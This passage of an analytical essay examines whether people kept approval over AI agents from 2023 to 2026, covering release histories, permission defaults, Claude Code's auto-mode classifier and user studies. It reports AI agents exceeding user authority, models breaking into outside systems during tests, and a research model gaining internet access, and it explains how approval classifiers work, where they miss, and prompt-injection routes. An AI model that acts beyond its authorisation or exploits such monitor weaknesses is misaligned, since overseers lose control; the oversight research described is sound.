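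Y = K^α × [A × (H + ωN)]^(1 − α)

where K is capital, A is the level of technology, H is the number of human workers, N is the number of AI agents and ω is the number of human workers that each agent is worth. The constant α, set at 0.35, determines how much capital contributes. In Tool World N is zero, so the workforce can grow only as fast as the population.

Across 1,000 simulations, Agent World grew by an average of 5.8% a year and Tool World by 2.0%. The average gap was 3.8 percentage points and the median gap was 2.6. By 2045 Agent World's economy was on average about 3.6 times larger than Tool World's, but a few runs with explosive growth greatly raise that average. Steady growth at the two median rates would make it only about 1.7 times larger. Tool World came out ahead in about 2% of runs.

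Sytsma presents these figures as an upper bound. The model assumes that agents are safe, that they can fully substitute for human workers, and that the transition causes no unemployment crisis or political backlash. It also assumes that every agent is at least as productive as an average worker, though Sytsma acknowledges that existing systems may fall short of this. Sytsma also points out that Agent World's faster growth is unsurprising, because the model ties Tool World's growth to population growth by definition.

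The estimate mainly helps explain why governments might hesitate to ban autonomous AI. It does not measure what one online shop would gain by turning off its permission prompts. It also gives some support to caution. Economies in which agents made up less than a quarter of researchers gained little, and the very large gains came only when the share passed 90%. Sytsma calculated that safety benefits worth between 1.2 and 2.8 years of current output would justify staying in Tool World until 2045, and called that threshold relatively modest.

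### What evidence would tell the views apart

Both sides can accept that some people will stay in the loop and others will leave it, so counting those who remain does little to settle the dispute. A person still in the loop is evidence for an objection only if they are there for the reason it gives.

Suppose the shop's programmer still approves every change to the payment code. The owner may fear a lawsuit, a regulation may require the approval, or the programmer may enjoy being in charge. Each of these reasons would support a different objection. But the programmer may also approve changes because the agent gets one in ten wrong, or because only the programmer knows what the shop wants. Neither of these reasons would support any of the objections. The best evidence is what happens when one of these conditions changes. For example, if the approvals stop as soon as a more reliable model arrives,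 the old model's mistakes were probably the reason for them.

Users who turn off permission prompts because they find them annoying weaken the consumer-control objection, but their choice doesn't show that competition rewards handing over control, because no competitor forced it.

It also matters whether the person really decides. Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting flawed proposals among an AI's real ones and counting how many the human reviewers reject. US airport security already does something similar by adding images of fictitious weapons to screeners' X-ray feeds. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test like this for the people who review AI agents' work at the leading companies. Without one, a high approval rate could mean either that the agent's proposals are good or that reviewers aren't checking them.

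| Objection | It holds if | It fails if | It is untested if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Companies restrict capable agents where they would have to pay for the damage, and relax the limits when someone else takes on the risk | Companies let agents act alone even where they expect to pay for serious mistakes | Agents cannot yet do the work well, or companies have no idea who would pay |
| Regulatory | Rules or professional norms keep a person making real decisions that a capable agent could make | Regulators permit autonomy, companies ignore the rules, or the required person approves everything unread | The rules are not yet in force, or agents cannot yet do the work well |
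| Consumer-control | Users keep approving a reliable agent's actions even when mistakes are harmless and easy to undo | Users hand over decisions they care about once a reliable agent is available | Users have no real choice, or the agent is too unreliable to leave alone |

The last column also allows a third reading, that it is too early to tell. On this reading, people limited agents' autonomy mainly because the agents were not good enough, and the legal consequences of releasing them will take years to arrive. Knight's program ran out of control for 45 minutes and the size of the loss was soon clear, yet the penalty came more than 14 months later. A lawsuit in which an agent's developer and deployer blame each other could easily take longer. If this reading is right, the record up to 2026 does not settle which side is correct.

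This reading is persuasive for work that depends on judgement and for what courts will eventually decide, but less so for what companies do in the meantime. The liability objection assumes that companies fear future lawsuits, and a company that releases an agent with few restrictions suggests by doing so that it doesn't fear them much. The reading is also less persuasive for well-specified software work, which agents can already do.

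## How quickly companies released agents, 2023 to 2026

From 2023 to 2025, the companies that make agents mostly weren't slow to release them. They should have been if fear of lawsuits, regulation or customers' reluctance was restraining them. OpenAI and Anthropic released agents that still made many mistakes, though they attached warnings and required approval for some steps. They moved three of these products from preview to wide release within three to six months. The clearest cases of holding back came in 2026, when OpenAI shelved a model that had done badly in the company's safety tests and twice paused some of its training.

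| Date | Release | Who could use it | The user's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 March 2023 | ChatGPT plugins (OpenAI) | A small group from a waitlist | Ask explicitly for an action |
| 30 March 2023 | Auto-GPT (Significant Gravitas) | Anyone with a paid OpenAI account | Approve actions, unless continuous mode is on |
| 22 October 2024 | Computer use (Anthropic) | Developers, in a public beta | Start with low-risk tasks, on Anthropic's advice |
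| 23 January 2025 | Operator (OpenAI) | US subscribers to the Pro plan | Approve orders and emails, enter passwords |
| 24 February 2025 | Claude Code preview (Anthropic) | Limited research preview | Stay in the loop "at every step" |
| 22 May 2025 | Claude Code general release | Paying customers | Approve edits and commands, by default |
| 17 July 2025 | ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | Pro, Plus and Team subscribers, but not yet in the European Economic Area or Switzerland | Approve purchases, supervise emails, log in |
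| 6 October 2025 | Codex general release (OpenAI) | Paying customers | Decide whether to merge finished code |
| By the end of 2025 | Comet (Perplexity) and Atlas (OpenAI) | The public | Comet: nothing once a task starts. Atlas: watch critical steps |

### A cautious release and an incautious one

OpenAI announced plugins for ChatGPT on 23 March 2023, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI debuts new plugin feature for ChatGPT* (2023). They connected the chatbot to outside services such as Expedia and Instacart to look things up and take limited actions for users. Before the launch, testers found that plugins without safeguards could send fraudulent emails, bypass safety restrictions and misuse information. OpenAI warned of "harmful or unintended actions" and gave these findings as one reason for starting with a small group of users. It also restricted its own plugins. The web browser could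 read pages but not submit forms, and the code interpreter ran programs without internet access.

A week later, anyone with a paid OpenAI account could run a far less restricted agent on OpenAI's models. Fortune (2023) reported that Toran Bruce Richards, the Edinburgh-based founder of Significant Gravitas, uploaded Auto-GPT to the code-sharing site GitHub on 30 March. Auto-GPT was a free scaffold that searched the web, saved files and used websites to pursue a goal the user typed in. By default, it waited for the user to type "y" before each action, though the user could also approve a series of actions at once. In continuous mode, it acted without waiting for approval.

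In its instructions for *Auto-GPT*, Significant Gravitas called continuous mode "potentially dangerous" and advised against it, because the program might run forever or do things the user would not normally authorise. Users also had to accept all the risks and agree to compensate the developers for any claims arising from their use of the software. AutoGPT's later documentation repeated the warning but still gave the command for switching continuous mode on.

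Auto-GPT's developers had evidently thought about liability, and tried to pass it to users with a disclaimer. The disclaimer might not protect them against an injured stranger, who never agreed to it. Still, it was an easy alternative to withholding autonomy, and the liability objection doesn't account for it. Auto-GPT is also a weak test because it was an experiment that its developers thought might do badly in complex business settings. Few people were likely to trust it with anything that could lead to an expensive lawsuit.

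Auto-GPT fits Sotala's prediction that newcomers would take the risk first, but its larger rivals took a while to follow. OpenAI released its own web agent 22 months later. The most likely explanation for the delay is that the agents were not good enough.

### From computer use to ChatGPT agent

In October 2024, the best computer-use agents still failed most of the time. Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which could move a cursor, click and type, scored 14.9% on OSWorld, a test of using a computer as a person would. The next-best system scored 7.8%. Claude reached 22% when allowed more steps. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) described the feature as "at times cumbersome and error-prone" and said Claude had trouble scrolling and dragging.

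Anthropic released it anyway, as a public beta, to get feedback from developers and improve it. The company had built classifiers to detect harmful use, and government safety institutes in the United States and Britain had tested the model before release. It had therefore been tested, as Pinker expected, but the tests had shown that it usually failed. Anthropic encouraged developers to begin with low-risk tasks but left the choice to them. Several companies were already trying it on jobs that took dozens or even hundreds of steps.

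OpenAI's Operator, released three months later, had more built-in restrictions. It could browse, fill in forms and compile a grocery order unasked, and a user could have several tasks running at the same time. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) listed the points at which a person came in:

- The user typed in passwords and payment details.
- Operator was supposed to ask before it completed a significant action, such as placing an order or sending an email.
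- On email and financial sites, the user had to supervise it closely.
- It was trained to refuse banking transactions and high-stakes decisions, such as whether to hire a job applicant.

These limits fit the weak form of the liability objection, since they mostly cover actions that could make someone lose money or a job. However, a company unconcerned about liability might choose the same limits, because customers would stop using an agent that lost their money.

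Customers showed little sign of badly needing OpenAI's Operator agent when it came out in January 2025. Axios' *OpenAI's Operator agent clicks, types and buys for you* (2025) noted that all the demonstrations were of tasks that are easy to do without an agent, such as buying concert tickets. It also described AI companies as racing to get AI out of the chat box, which supports the case that competition speeds up releases. The companies seem to have been competing for position in a future market, since Operator saved people so little work at the time.

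OpenAI had planned to offer Operator more widely once it was confident in the product's "safety and usability at scale". It did so on 17 July 2025, 175 days after Operator's release, by merging it into ChatGPT agent, which could also run code, edit spreadsheets, read a user's Gmail and repeat tasks on a schedule. OpenAI said in *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) that new safeguards had significantly reduced the risk, but that with more tools and more users the "overall risk profile is higher".

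The restrictions stayed much the same. ChatGPT agent asked before it made a purchase, required supervision when it sent emails and refused bank transfers. But OpenAI relied on training the model to ask for permission, while Claude Code's scaffold stops and shows a permission prompt. A model trained to ask must first recognise that an action matters. It might fail to do so when a person is most needed, for example after a prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in a web page for the agent to obey. OpenAI also had other defences, including monitoring for such attacks.

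OpenAI advertised the product by promising customers "you're always in control", so it evidently thought they cared about control. It also said it would keep adjusting how much oversight users had to provide, to make the agent more useful. Both statements fit the weak form of the consumer-control objection, in which people want a veto but would rather not use it often.

### Coding agents

Claude Code went from preview to general release in 87 days. Anthropic's announcement of the preview, *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, described an agent that could edit files, run tests and send finished code to a shared repository while "keeping you in the loop at every step". In early testing, the agent had completed in one pass some tasks that would take a person at least 45 minutes.

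Anthropic released the product generally in May, citing very positive feedback from the preview. It now advertised tasks that ran in the background, and reported that a customer, Rakuten, had left the new Claude Opus 4 model to work independently for seven hours on a demanding revision of existing code. Permission prompts were still the default, but Anthropic was now promoting the product's independence, which it had hardly mentioned in February.

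OpenAI released Codex as a research preview in May 2025 and made it generally available almost five months later, on 6 October. In September, OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) promoted an upgraded version partly on its ability to work independently. By the general release, daily use had grown more than tenfold in two months. OpenAI's *Codex is now generally available* (2025) presented the release as a response to how quickly developers were adopting the product.

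That release also gave companies new ways to restrict the agent. Their administrators could impose safer default settings on employees, monitor what Codex did and remove sensitive information from its working environments. This suggests that business customers wanted to control the agent through central limits, which do not require anyone to approve individual actions.

Nearly all of OpenAI's own engineers used Codex by October, up from just over half in July, and they merged 70% more code changes each week. Codex also reviewed almost every change before it went into use. OpenAI thus trusted the agent with much of the work, but the company did not say how many of those changes a person also reviewed, so the figures don't show whether people still made the final decision.

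In all these cases, the companies gave demand or feedback as the reason for widening access. None described a test the agent had to pass first, though they may have had one. The coding agents could also spread quickly because programmers already had ways to catch and reverse bad changes before customers saw them, whereas a sent email or a completed purchase is harder to undo.

### The AI Agent Index

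Staufer and colleagues' index of agents available at the end of 2025 offers a wider sample than announcements from two companies. They used AI research tools to find 95 candidates and kept the 30 that met three sets of criteria. An agent had to work with limited supervision, make at least three tool calls by itself, change things outside the chat and handle varied tasks. It also had to be prominent, for example by having 10,000 web searches or a developer worth at least $1 billion. The public also had to be able to use it without engineering skills.

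The 30 agents were 12 chat products, 13 platforms for automating business processes and five browser agents. Seven of the researchers recorded 45 pieces of information about each agent, such as its release date, its approval requirements and any outside safety tests. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the companies made substantial comments.

Companies released 24 of the 30 products, or gave them major new agent features, in 2024 and 2025. A list of products on sale at the end of 2025 was likely to contain mostly recent ones, but the researchers also found that releases were becoming more frequent.

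Autonomy depended heavily on the type of product. Ordinary chat assistants mostly stayed at L1 to L3 because they waited for the user after each turn, while browser agents operated at L4 to L5. On several business platforms, an employee designed the agent step by step, but the finished agent then ran at up to L5. On six platforms, an incoming email or a database change could start an agent that completed its task without anyone's involvement.

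Approval requirements also varied. Three agents that work through typed commands asked for approval before editing files or running programs. Four browser agents asked only at high-risk steps such as logging in and paying. HubSpot's Breeze required approval by default, but an agent that started automatically could run in the background without it. Four agents had no documented way to stop them: Breeze, Alibaba's MobileAgent, IBM's watsonx and n8n. On some other business platforms, customers could stop all their agents at once but not individual ones.

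Comet and ChatGPT agent can both shop on a website for a user. ChatGPT agent stopped for approval at the checkout, while Comet carried on once the user had started it. Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation or outside testing of Comet, and security researchers had shown in 2025 that it could be made to follow commands written on a malicious web page. Comet was therefore the kind of less cautious competitor that Sotala and Yampolskiy thought would force others to hand over control. Even so, OpenAI had not dropped its approval step for purchases by the end of 2025.

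The researchers looked for eight kinds of safety information about each of 30 agents, or 240 entries, and found nothing public for 135 of those entries. Business platforms were missing 66% of their entries, browser agents 60%, and chat products 44%. Claude Code was the only agent with all eight entries filled, while Manus and Moonshot's agent had one each. The researchers found no information about testing by outsiders for 23 of the agents.

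An empty entry means only that Staufer and colleagues found no public information. A company may have tested its agent thoroughly and kept the results to itself, perhaps on a lawyer's advice. The empty entries therefore don't establish that legal or regulatory pressure was weak, although strong pressure might have led companies to publish more evidence of care. The researchers also did not test the products, so an agent described as asking before every payment might sometimes fail to ask.

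How the researchers chose the products matters even more for the 2010s predictions. They included only agents with a fair amount of autonomy and excluded limited previews and systems that companies kept for internal use. An agent that a nervous company cancelled, or sold as a tool that only gave advice, would not be on the list. The index therefore shows that many companies, including large ones with a lot to lose, were willing to release autonomous products, but not how many others decided against it.

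### OpenClaw and the 2026 releases

OpenClaw, an open-source agent previously called Clawdbot and Moltbot, was the best-known new agent of early 2026. Staufer and colleagues thought that OpenClaw and Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had arguably raised attention and concern to new levels. By 2 February, CNBC was reporting on worldwide excitement and fear about OpenClaw. On 8 February, The Decoder reported that malicious "skills" (add-ons for the agent) were delivering malware to users.

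Open-source agents make the strong form of every objection harder to defend. Once the code is public, the developer cannot recall it, and people who want an autonomous agent do not need a cautious company's approval. The objections then depend on how the people who run the agent behave, and those people may not know what they would be liable for if it harmed someone.

The large developers kept releasing models for agents to run on. Meta released Muse Wonder in October 2026, claiming the best results yet on agent tasks, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Both releases came after Anthropic, Meta and Google had acknowledged that their models had broken into outside companies' systems during tests.

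### What OpenAI held back

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September after internal safety tests, Reuters reported. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead.

This is strong evidence that a leading developer will sometimes give up a planned launch for safety reasons. The delay was short, though, since customers had a newer model by November.

In August 2026, OpenAI also announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. In November, the company reported that it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

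A company that withholds a model from customers can still use it internally as an agent. For those who worry that people will willingly hand control to AI, a lab that hands its own research to an agent it considers too dangerous to sell has already taken a large step in that direction.

### Which objection these decisions support

OpenAI apparently shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own safety tests. These tests fit the broad version of the regulatory objection best, since Pinker expected engineers to test AI before use and hold it to safety norms. No regulator is known to have ordered the decision. In a separate case, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, as Lawfare reported. A norm that a company enforces on itself is weaker than a law, because the company writes the tests and decides what counts as passing.

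Fear of liability may have contributed, because releasing a model that has failed a safety test gives evidence to anyone who later sues. But if liability had been OpenAI's only concern, it could have restricted GPT-6.1 Astra's riskiest uses, as it had with bank transfers, or made customers accept the risk. Instead, it withdrew the whole model. Liability is an even weaker explanation for the pauses, because those models were still in training and had no customers.

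The consumer-control objection has almost no support. Customers would dislike an agent that deceived them or exceeded its instructions, so a model that did badly in safety tests may have been less attractive to sell. But a customer who wants an agent to obey may still be happy to let it work alone, and a better-behaved model would make that easier.

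## Whether users kept the approval step

Users' own settings are more direct evidence on the consumer-control objection than companies' release decisions. Most of this evidence comes from coding agents, because their users could choose whether to approve each action or let the agent run. Many let it run, and during 2025 and 2026 the companies made that the default for much of the work. But users still rejected plans and corrected finished work, so it is less clear that they stopped caring about control.

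### The default settings

Codex began with strict defaults. The command-line version that OpenAI offered in April 2025 could read files freely, but the user had to approve every edit and every other command. On 17 April, OpenAI (2025) fixed a fault that had let supposedly safe commands run without approval.

By late August, OpenAI's *Sandbox & approvals* (2025) described a new default called Auto, under which Codex edited files and ran commands in the project folder without asking. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* shows the same arrangement in May 2026. Codex still needed the user's approval to use the network or edit files outside the folder. OpenAI dropped the approval step first where mistakes were easiest to undo. It recommended Auto only for folders under version control, which records each change so that a programmer can reverse it, and recommended letting Codex read but not edit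 files in other folders.

OpenAI was still fairly cautious in September 2026. Its *权限* ("Permissions") advised users to start with the mode that asks for approval at these boundaries. Users of the desktop app had to enable the freer modes in the settings before they could select them.

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, closed its "Ask Every Time" setting to new users on 22 May 2026, according to its *Run Modes*, though they could recreate it by leaving their list of trusted actions empty. A week later, Cursor introduced Auto-review as the recommended default. In this mode, trusted commands run immediately, others run in a sandbox where possible, and an AI classifier reviews the rest. Cursor's cloud agents never ask for approval because each runs on its own machine.

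Claude Code kept its approval prompts longest. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) described the existing default, which prompted users for every file edit and command, as "purposefully conservative". On 24 March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a second AI system decides whether each action may go ahead, as an optional preview. Anthropic made it generally available in July and the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August. Users who had set a different default kept it, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Later versions start in auto mode on every plan, though Anthropic's *Permission modes* lists an exception for organisations that have applied the company's settings for US health-privacy law.

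| Date | Product | What the agent did by default without asking the user |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Codex, command line | Read files |
| By late August 2025 | Codex, command line | Read and edited files and ran commands in the project folder |
| 29 May 2026 | Cursor | Ran trusted and sandboxed commands, and others that a classifier allowed (recommended default) |
| Until 13 August 2026 | Claude Code | Read files |
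| From 14 August 2026 | Claude Code on Pro, Max and Team plans | Edited project files, and took other actions that a classifier allowed |

The three companies introduced automatic reviewers between late March and late May 2026, which suggests they were competing. Anthropic's customers could have switched to a rival that interrupted them less.

Use of Claude Code without approval prompts is much better evidence of what users wanted if it dates from before August 2026, because users then had to turn the prompts off themselves. After the default changed that month, someone running it without prompts may never have opened the settings.

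Some users may have turned on Auto-review by accident. In *Run mode not respected*, a July 2026 post on Cursor's forum, a user complained that approving one command with a pre-ticked "auto-review" box had replaced the stricter setting they had chosen. This is only one complaint, but it is a reason not to assume that everyone on Auto-review chose it.

### How auto mode decides

Auto mode gives the job of approving actions to a second AI model, called the classifier. Claude Code deals with each proposed action in this order:

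1. It checks the user's own rules, which can allow an action, forbid it or require a permission prompt. It sets aside any rule so broad that it would let almost any command through.
2. If no rule settles the matter, it allows actions that only read information and edits to files in the project folder. There are a few exceptions, such as edits to protected configuration files.
3. It sends nearly everything else to the classifier, including most commands and web requests. A quick first check answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If that check flags the action, the classifier reasons through the case and makes the final decision.
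4. If the classifier blocks the action, Claude receives the reason and can look for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier receives the user's messages and the proposed actions, but that Anthropic removes Claude's explanations so that they cannot lead the classifier to a bad decision. Anthropic also removes the files and web pages Claude has read, since an attacker may have planted instructions in them. A separate check scans those files and pages for prompt injections.

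In the case of the shop that charges customers twice, the agent could edit the payment code without review because the file is in the project folder. Running the tests might need the classifier's approval, which it would probably give. By default, the classifier would block the agent from putting the new version live. If the programmer has written "don't deploy until I've looked", the classifier should enforce that too, but it relies on rereading the conversation each time, so it can lose the instruction if Claude Code shortens a long session.

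Adding the second stage means fewer ordinary actions are blocked, but more unwanted ones get through. On 10,000 ordinary actions by Claude Code inside Anthropic, the quick check alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5%, and adding the second stage cut this to 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, the full system let 17% through, compared with about 7% for the quick check alone. With so few cases, the full system's true rate could easily be 10% or 30%.

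In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user might ask Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change without meaning that Claude could overwrite the project's history. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action. *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, published on besthub.dev, summarises a harsher outside test, in which an early version failed to stop most actions that exceeded the user's authority.

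### What experienced users did

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy covers a period when Claude Code still showed prompts by default. New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, turned on full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with about 10 sessions to around 9% among more experienced ones. (A turn is the time from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.)

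The increase in auto-approve may reflect who keeps using the product as much as how people change. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study came out on 18 February 2026, so a user with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who disliked handing work to an agent may have stopped using the product long before their 750th session.

The increase in interruptions is also hard to interpret, because a new user can refuse an action at the prompt, while a user on auto-approve has to interrupt it. Interruptions would rise even if both users objected equally often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concluded from the same study that experienced users do not intervene much more often. Even experienced users let about 91% of turns run without interrupting.

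Most interruptions do not seem to come from a wish to be in charge. When Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 of them by cause, the most common was users supplying missing technical information or a correction (32%), followed by Claude being slow, getting stuck or doing too much (17%). Only 7% happened because users wanted to take the next step themselves, such as testing or deploying the code.

The longest stretches of unattended work grew quickly. The longest one in a thousand turns lasted under 25 minutes in early autumn 2025 and over 45 minutes by January 2026, then fell slightly. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds throughout. The longest turns grew steadily rather than jumping with each new model, so better models were probably not the only cause. Anthropic suggests that heavy users were also building trust and attempting more ambitious work.

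Reliability also mattered. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This is what one would expect if people had intervened mainly because the agent made mistakes. These figures are weak evidence about other users, because Anthropic's staff know the product unusually well and have reasons to want it to succeed.

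The study also examined 998,481 tool calls by agents that other companies and developers had built on Claude. About 73% appeared to have a person in the loop in some way, and only 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. People appeared to be involved in 67% of calls for highly complex tasks, compared with 87% for the simplest. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, which may be why involvement was lower on complex tasks, even though people might be expected to guard the most important decisions more closely.

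These percentages describe one company's customers, and Claude assigned the labels. Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper limits, but they may also be too low, because a business can have a person check the agent's output later, where Anthropic cannot see it. Some of the riskier actions were probably tests.

### An outside check

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from outside the companies that sell agents. It collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source programmers who agreed to publish their logs. The sessions covered eight widely used coding agents, but about 69% of the data came from Claude Code.

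Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, about the rate Anthropic found among its new users. In another 45.7% of turns, they objected by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting that something had failed. Only about 59% of the code the agents wrote remained in what users finally saved to their projects.

At the same time, users were leaving more of the coding to the agent. The share of sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the saved code grew from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months. Users kept 65% of the agent's code in these sessions, compared with 56% when they wrote some of the code themselves. Baumann and colleagues could not tell whether this was because the code was better or because users checked it less. Less checking would be worrying, because code from these sessions introduced about 3.8 times as many security vulnerabilities per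 line as code that people wrote themselves.

The sample leans towards enthusiasts, since each programmer had installed a logging tool and chosen to publish their sessions. Such people are probably more comfortable with agents than most, which makes the number of objections more striking. AI models labelled the objections, though the researchers had first compared the models' labels with their own.

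Baumann and colleagues found that agents rarely asked for clarification, whereas Anthropic reported that Claude Code asked questions more often than users interrupted it. Baumann and colleagues' data mostly come from later in 2026. Auto mode may have widened the difference, because it encourages Claude to keep working instead of asking. A user who switches to auto mode can therefore lose some of the agent's questions as well as the permission prompts.

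### Whether approval was control

An approval step gives users control only if they might refuse. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that when approvals become a formality, an agent has more autonomy in practice than its settings indicate. It recommends recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject proposals.

Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts, by Anthropic's count in August 2026. This rate alone does not show that they had stopped paying attention, because most prompts are for harmless commands. OpenAI's automatic reviewer, which is not subject to fatigue, also approves about 99% of the requests it reviews.

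Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, 13 times the rejection rate for individual actions. This fits Drexler's expectation that people would delegate tactical decisions and keep strategic ones. Plans are also easier to judge than shell commands, since they are written in ordinary language and describe what the user will get.

Many users had already found ways around the prompts. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written rules to pre-approve some commands, and many of the rules were broad enough to let nearly anything run. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks bypassed. The rest began with at least some protection, perhaps partly because prompts were the default at the time and users left the setting unchanged.

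Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, found that a sizable minority of OpenAI staff using Codex had pre-approved every command beginning with "python", a category that can do almost anything. They argue that frequent approval prompts make people less safe by leading them to give the agent full access or approve commands they do not understand.

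Their alternative keeps the sandbox but has a second agent review requests to act outside it. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user under manual approval. The reviewing agent allowed 713 of them and refused seven, and Codex found a safer way to continue after four of those refusals. Only three actions led to a question for the user.

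### The dangerous-command test

Anthropic ran the kind of test that Pistillo and colleagues had recommended, though on paid participants rather than staff at an AI company. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were joining a coding study but not which behaviour it would measure. At some point in each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous would happen if the tester approved it.

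Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode stopped by itself, so human review added almost nothing for commands like these.

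Approval fatigue explains only part of the result. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after more than 50 prompts, so repetition made them less likely to refuse. But even early on, they approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. They may not have understood the commands, or may have assumed that nobody would put anything dangerous in a paid study.

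The testers had little reason to be careful, because they worked in a mock environment and had no code or customers of their own to lose. A programmer with access to a real payment system would probably read more closely. The test may also have favoured the classifier by using obviously dangerous commands. In Anthropic's earlier results, the classifier's main weakness was judging whether the user had agreed to a risky action, which the user knows best. The gap might have been smaller if the danger had depended on what the user wanted.

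Anthropic also compared real sessions from those its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. A model judged that 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This suggests the result was not just a product of the artificial test. However, users chose their own modes, and those in auto mode may have been doing safer work or giving clearer instructions. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they do not measure how often harm occurs in either mode.

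Anthropic has a commercial interest in these findings. It sells access to Claude, which is more useful if it can run for hours without waiting for approval, and it announced the new default in the same post as the test results. Anthropic says that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more proposed code changes. It also chose both the test and the comparison. This doesn't make the results wrong, and Anthropic published some unflattering figures as well.

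Willison, the programmer whose definition of an agent Anthropic had borrowed, agreed that auto mode was better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But Willison (2026) pointed out that auto mode still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. Willison worried more about prompt injection than about accidents. For example, a malicious software package could tell the agent that the tests won't work until it runs another program. This looks like normal setup, and Willison could not see how any version of auto mode would catch it.

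Anthropic had commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test prompt injection, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models it tested in auto mode. Willison wanted more independent confirmation before believing that Anthropic had solved the problem. The test is weak evidence about auto mode itself, because most of the resistance evidently came from the models. Attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even with the permission checks bypassed. Willison preferred to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm, which would work even if both the user and the classifier missed an attack.

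### Ordinary consumers

Programmers are unusual customers because they can test an agent's work and usually reverse it, and their job is often to get more of it done. Someone who asks an agent to buy a sofa may not discover a mistake until the sofa arrives.

People's stated preferences are a poor guide to which controls they will use, as with the drivers who said they wanted a steering wheel in a self-driving car. Claude Code similarly lets users in auto mode bring back the approval prompts with one keyboard shortcut, but a user may want that option and never use it.

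Use of agents outside programming was still small in early 2026. Software engineering made up nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample, while e-commerce, finance, sales and customer service each made up a few percent at most. Some of the imbalance comes from counting individual actions, since a coding task can involve hundreds while a purchase may need only a few. The sample also covers only agents that run on Claude through its public API, so it leaves out OpenAI's shopping and browsing agents.

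A person who ignores an agent like Operator may love making decisions, or may just find the shop's own website quicker, so low use would not show that shoppers refused to give up control. If the consumer-control objection is right, people should use these agents more when the agents ask for approval more often.

Differences between current products could provide a test of how much shoppers care about making the final decision. ChatGPT agent stops for approval before it buys anything, while Perplexity's Comet proceeds without stopping. In two of the five browser agents that Staufer and colleagues studied, the user has no easy way to step in once a task has begun. If shoppers care a great deal about the final decision, they should prefer the agents that ask, provided that these are otherwise as good. User totals alone wouldn't show this preference, since people also choose a browser agent for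 its price, speed or maker.

Anthropic is now extending auto mode well beyond programmers. On 22 October 2026 it announced that the setting would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans from the following week. It said it had used findings from internal and outside testing to strengthen auto mode across its products, but the safety figures it published are for Claude Code. Many of the affected customers will have no version control to undo mistakes. Their reaction will test the consumer-control objection better than programmers' behaviour has, although it will again be hard to tell whether users approve of the new default or are indifferent to it.

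### From approving to supervising

Anthropic's interpretation is that experienced users moved from approving actions to supervising the agent. A less flattering one is that they gave up control because it was tedious.

How users handled permission prompts fits the less flattering interpretation quite well. They approved nearly all of them, pre-approved whole classes of commands, and bypassed the checks in a quarter of sessions, at a time when doing so left no automatic reviewer in place. People who valued making each decision would not behave this way. The strong form of the consumer-control objection therefore fails for coding agents, since many Claude Code users had stopped approving individual actions while the product still showed prompts by default.

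Users' responses to plans and results are evidence that they supervised the agents. They rejected two plans in five, objected in nearly half of turns and discarded much of the code. A business owner who sends back half of an employee's reports still controls the work, even without watching the employee type. This kind of supervision is close to the weak form of the objection, in which people keep a veto and the decisions they care about. It also resembles the forecasting experiments, where most people accepted an algorithm when they had a small amount of influence.

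Checking results afterwards suits code much better than emails or payments, which have already gone out by the time the user sees them. Users may not have considered that difference when they turned off approval prompts, since a single setting can cover both kinds of action.

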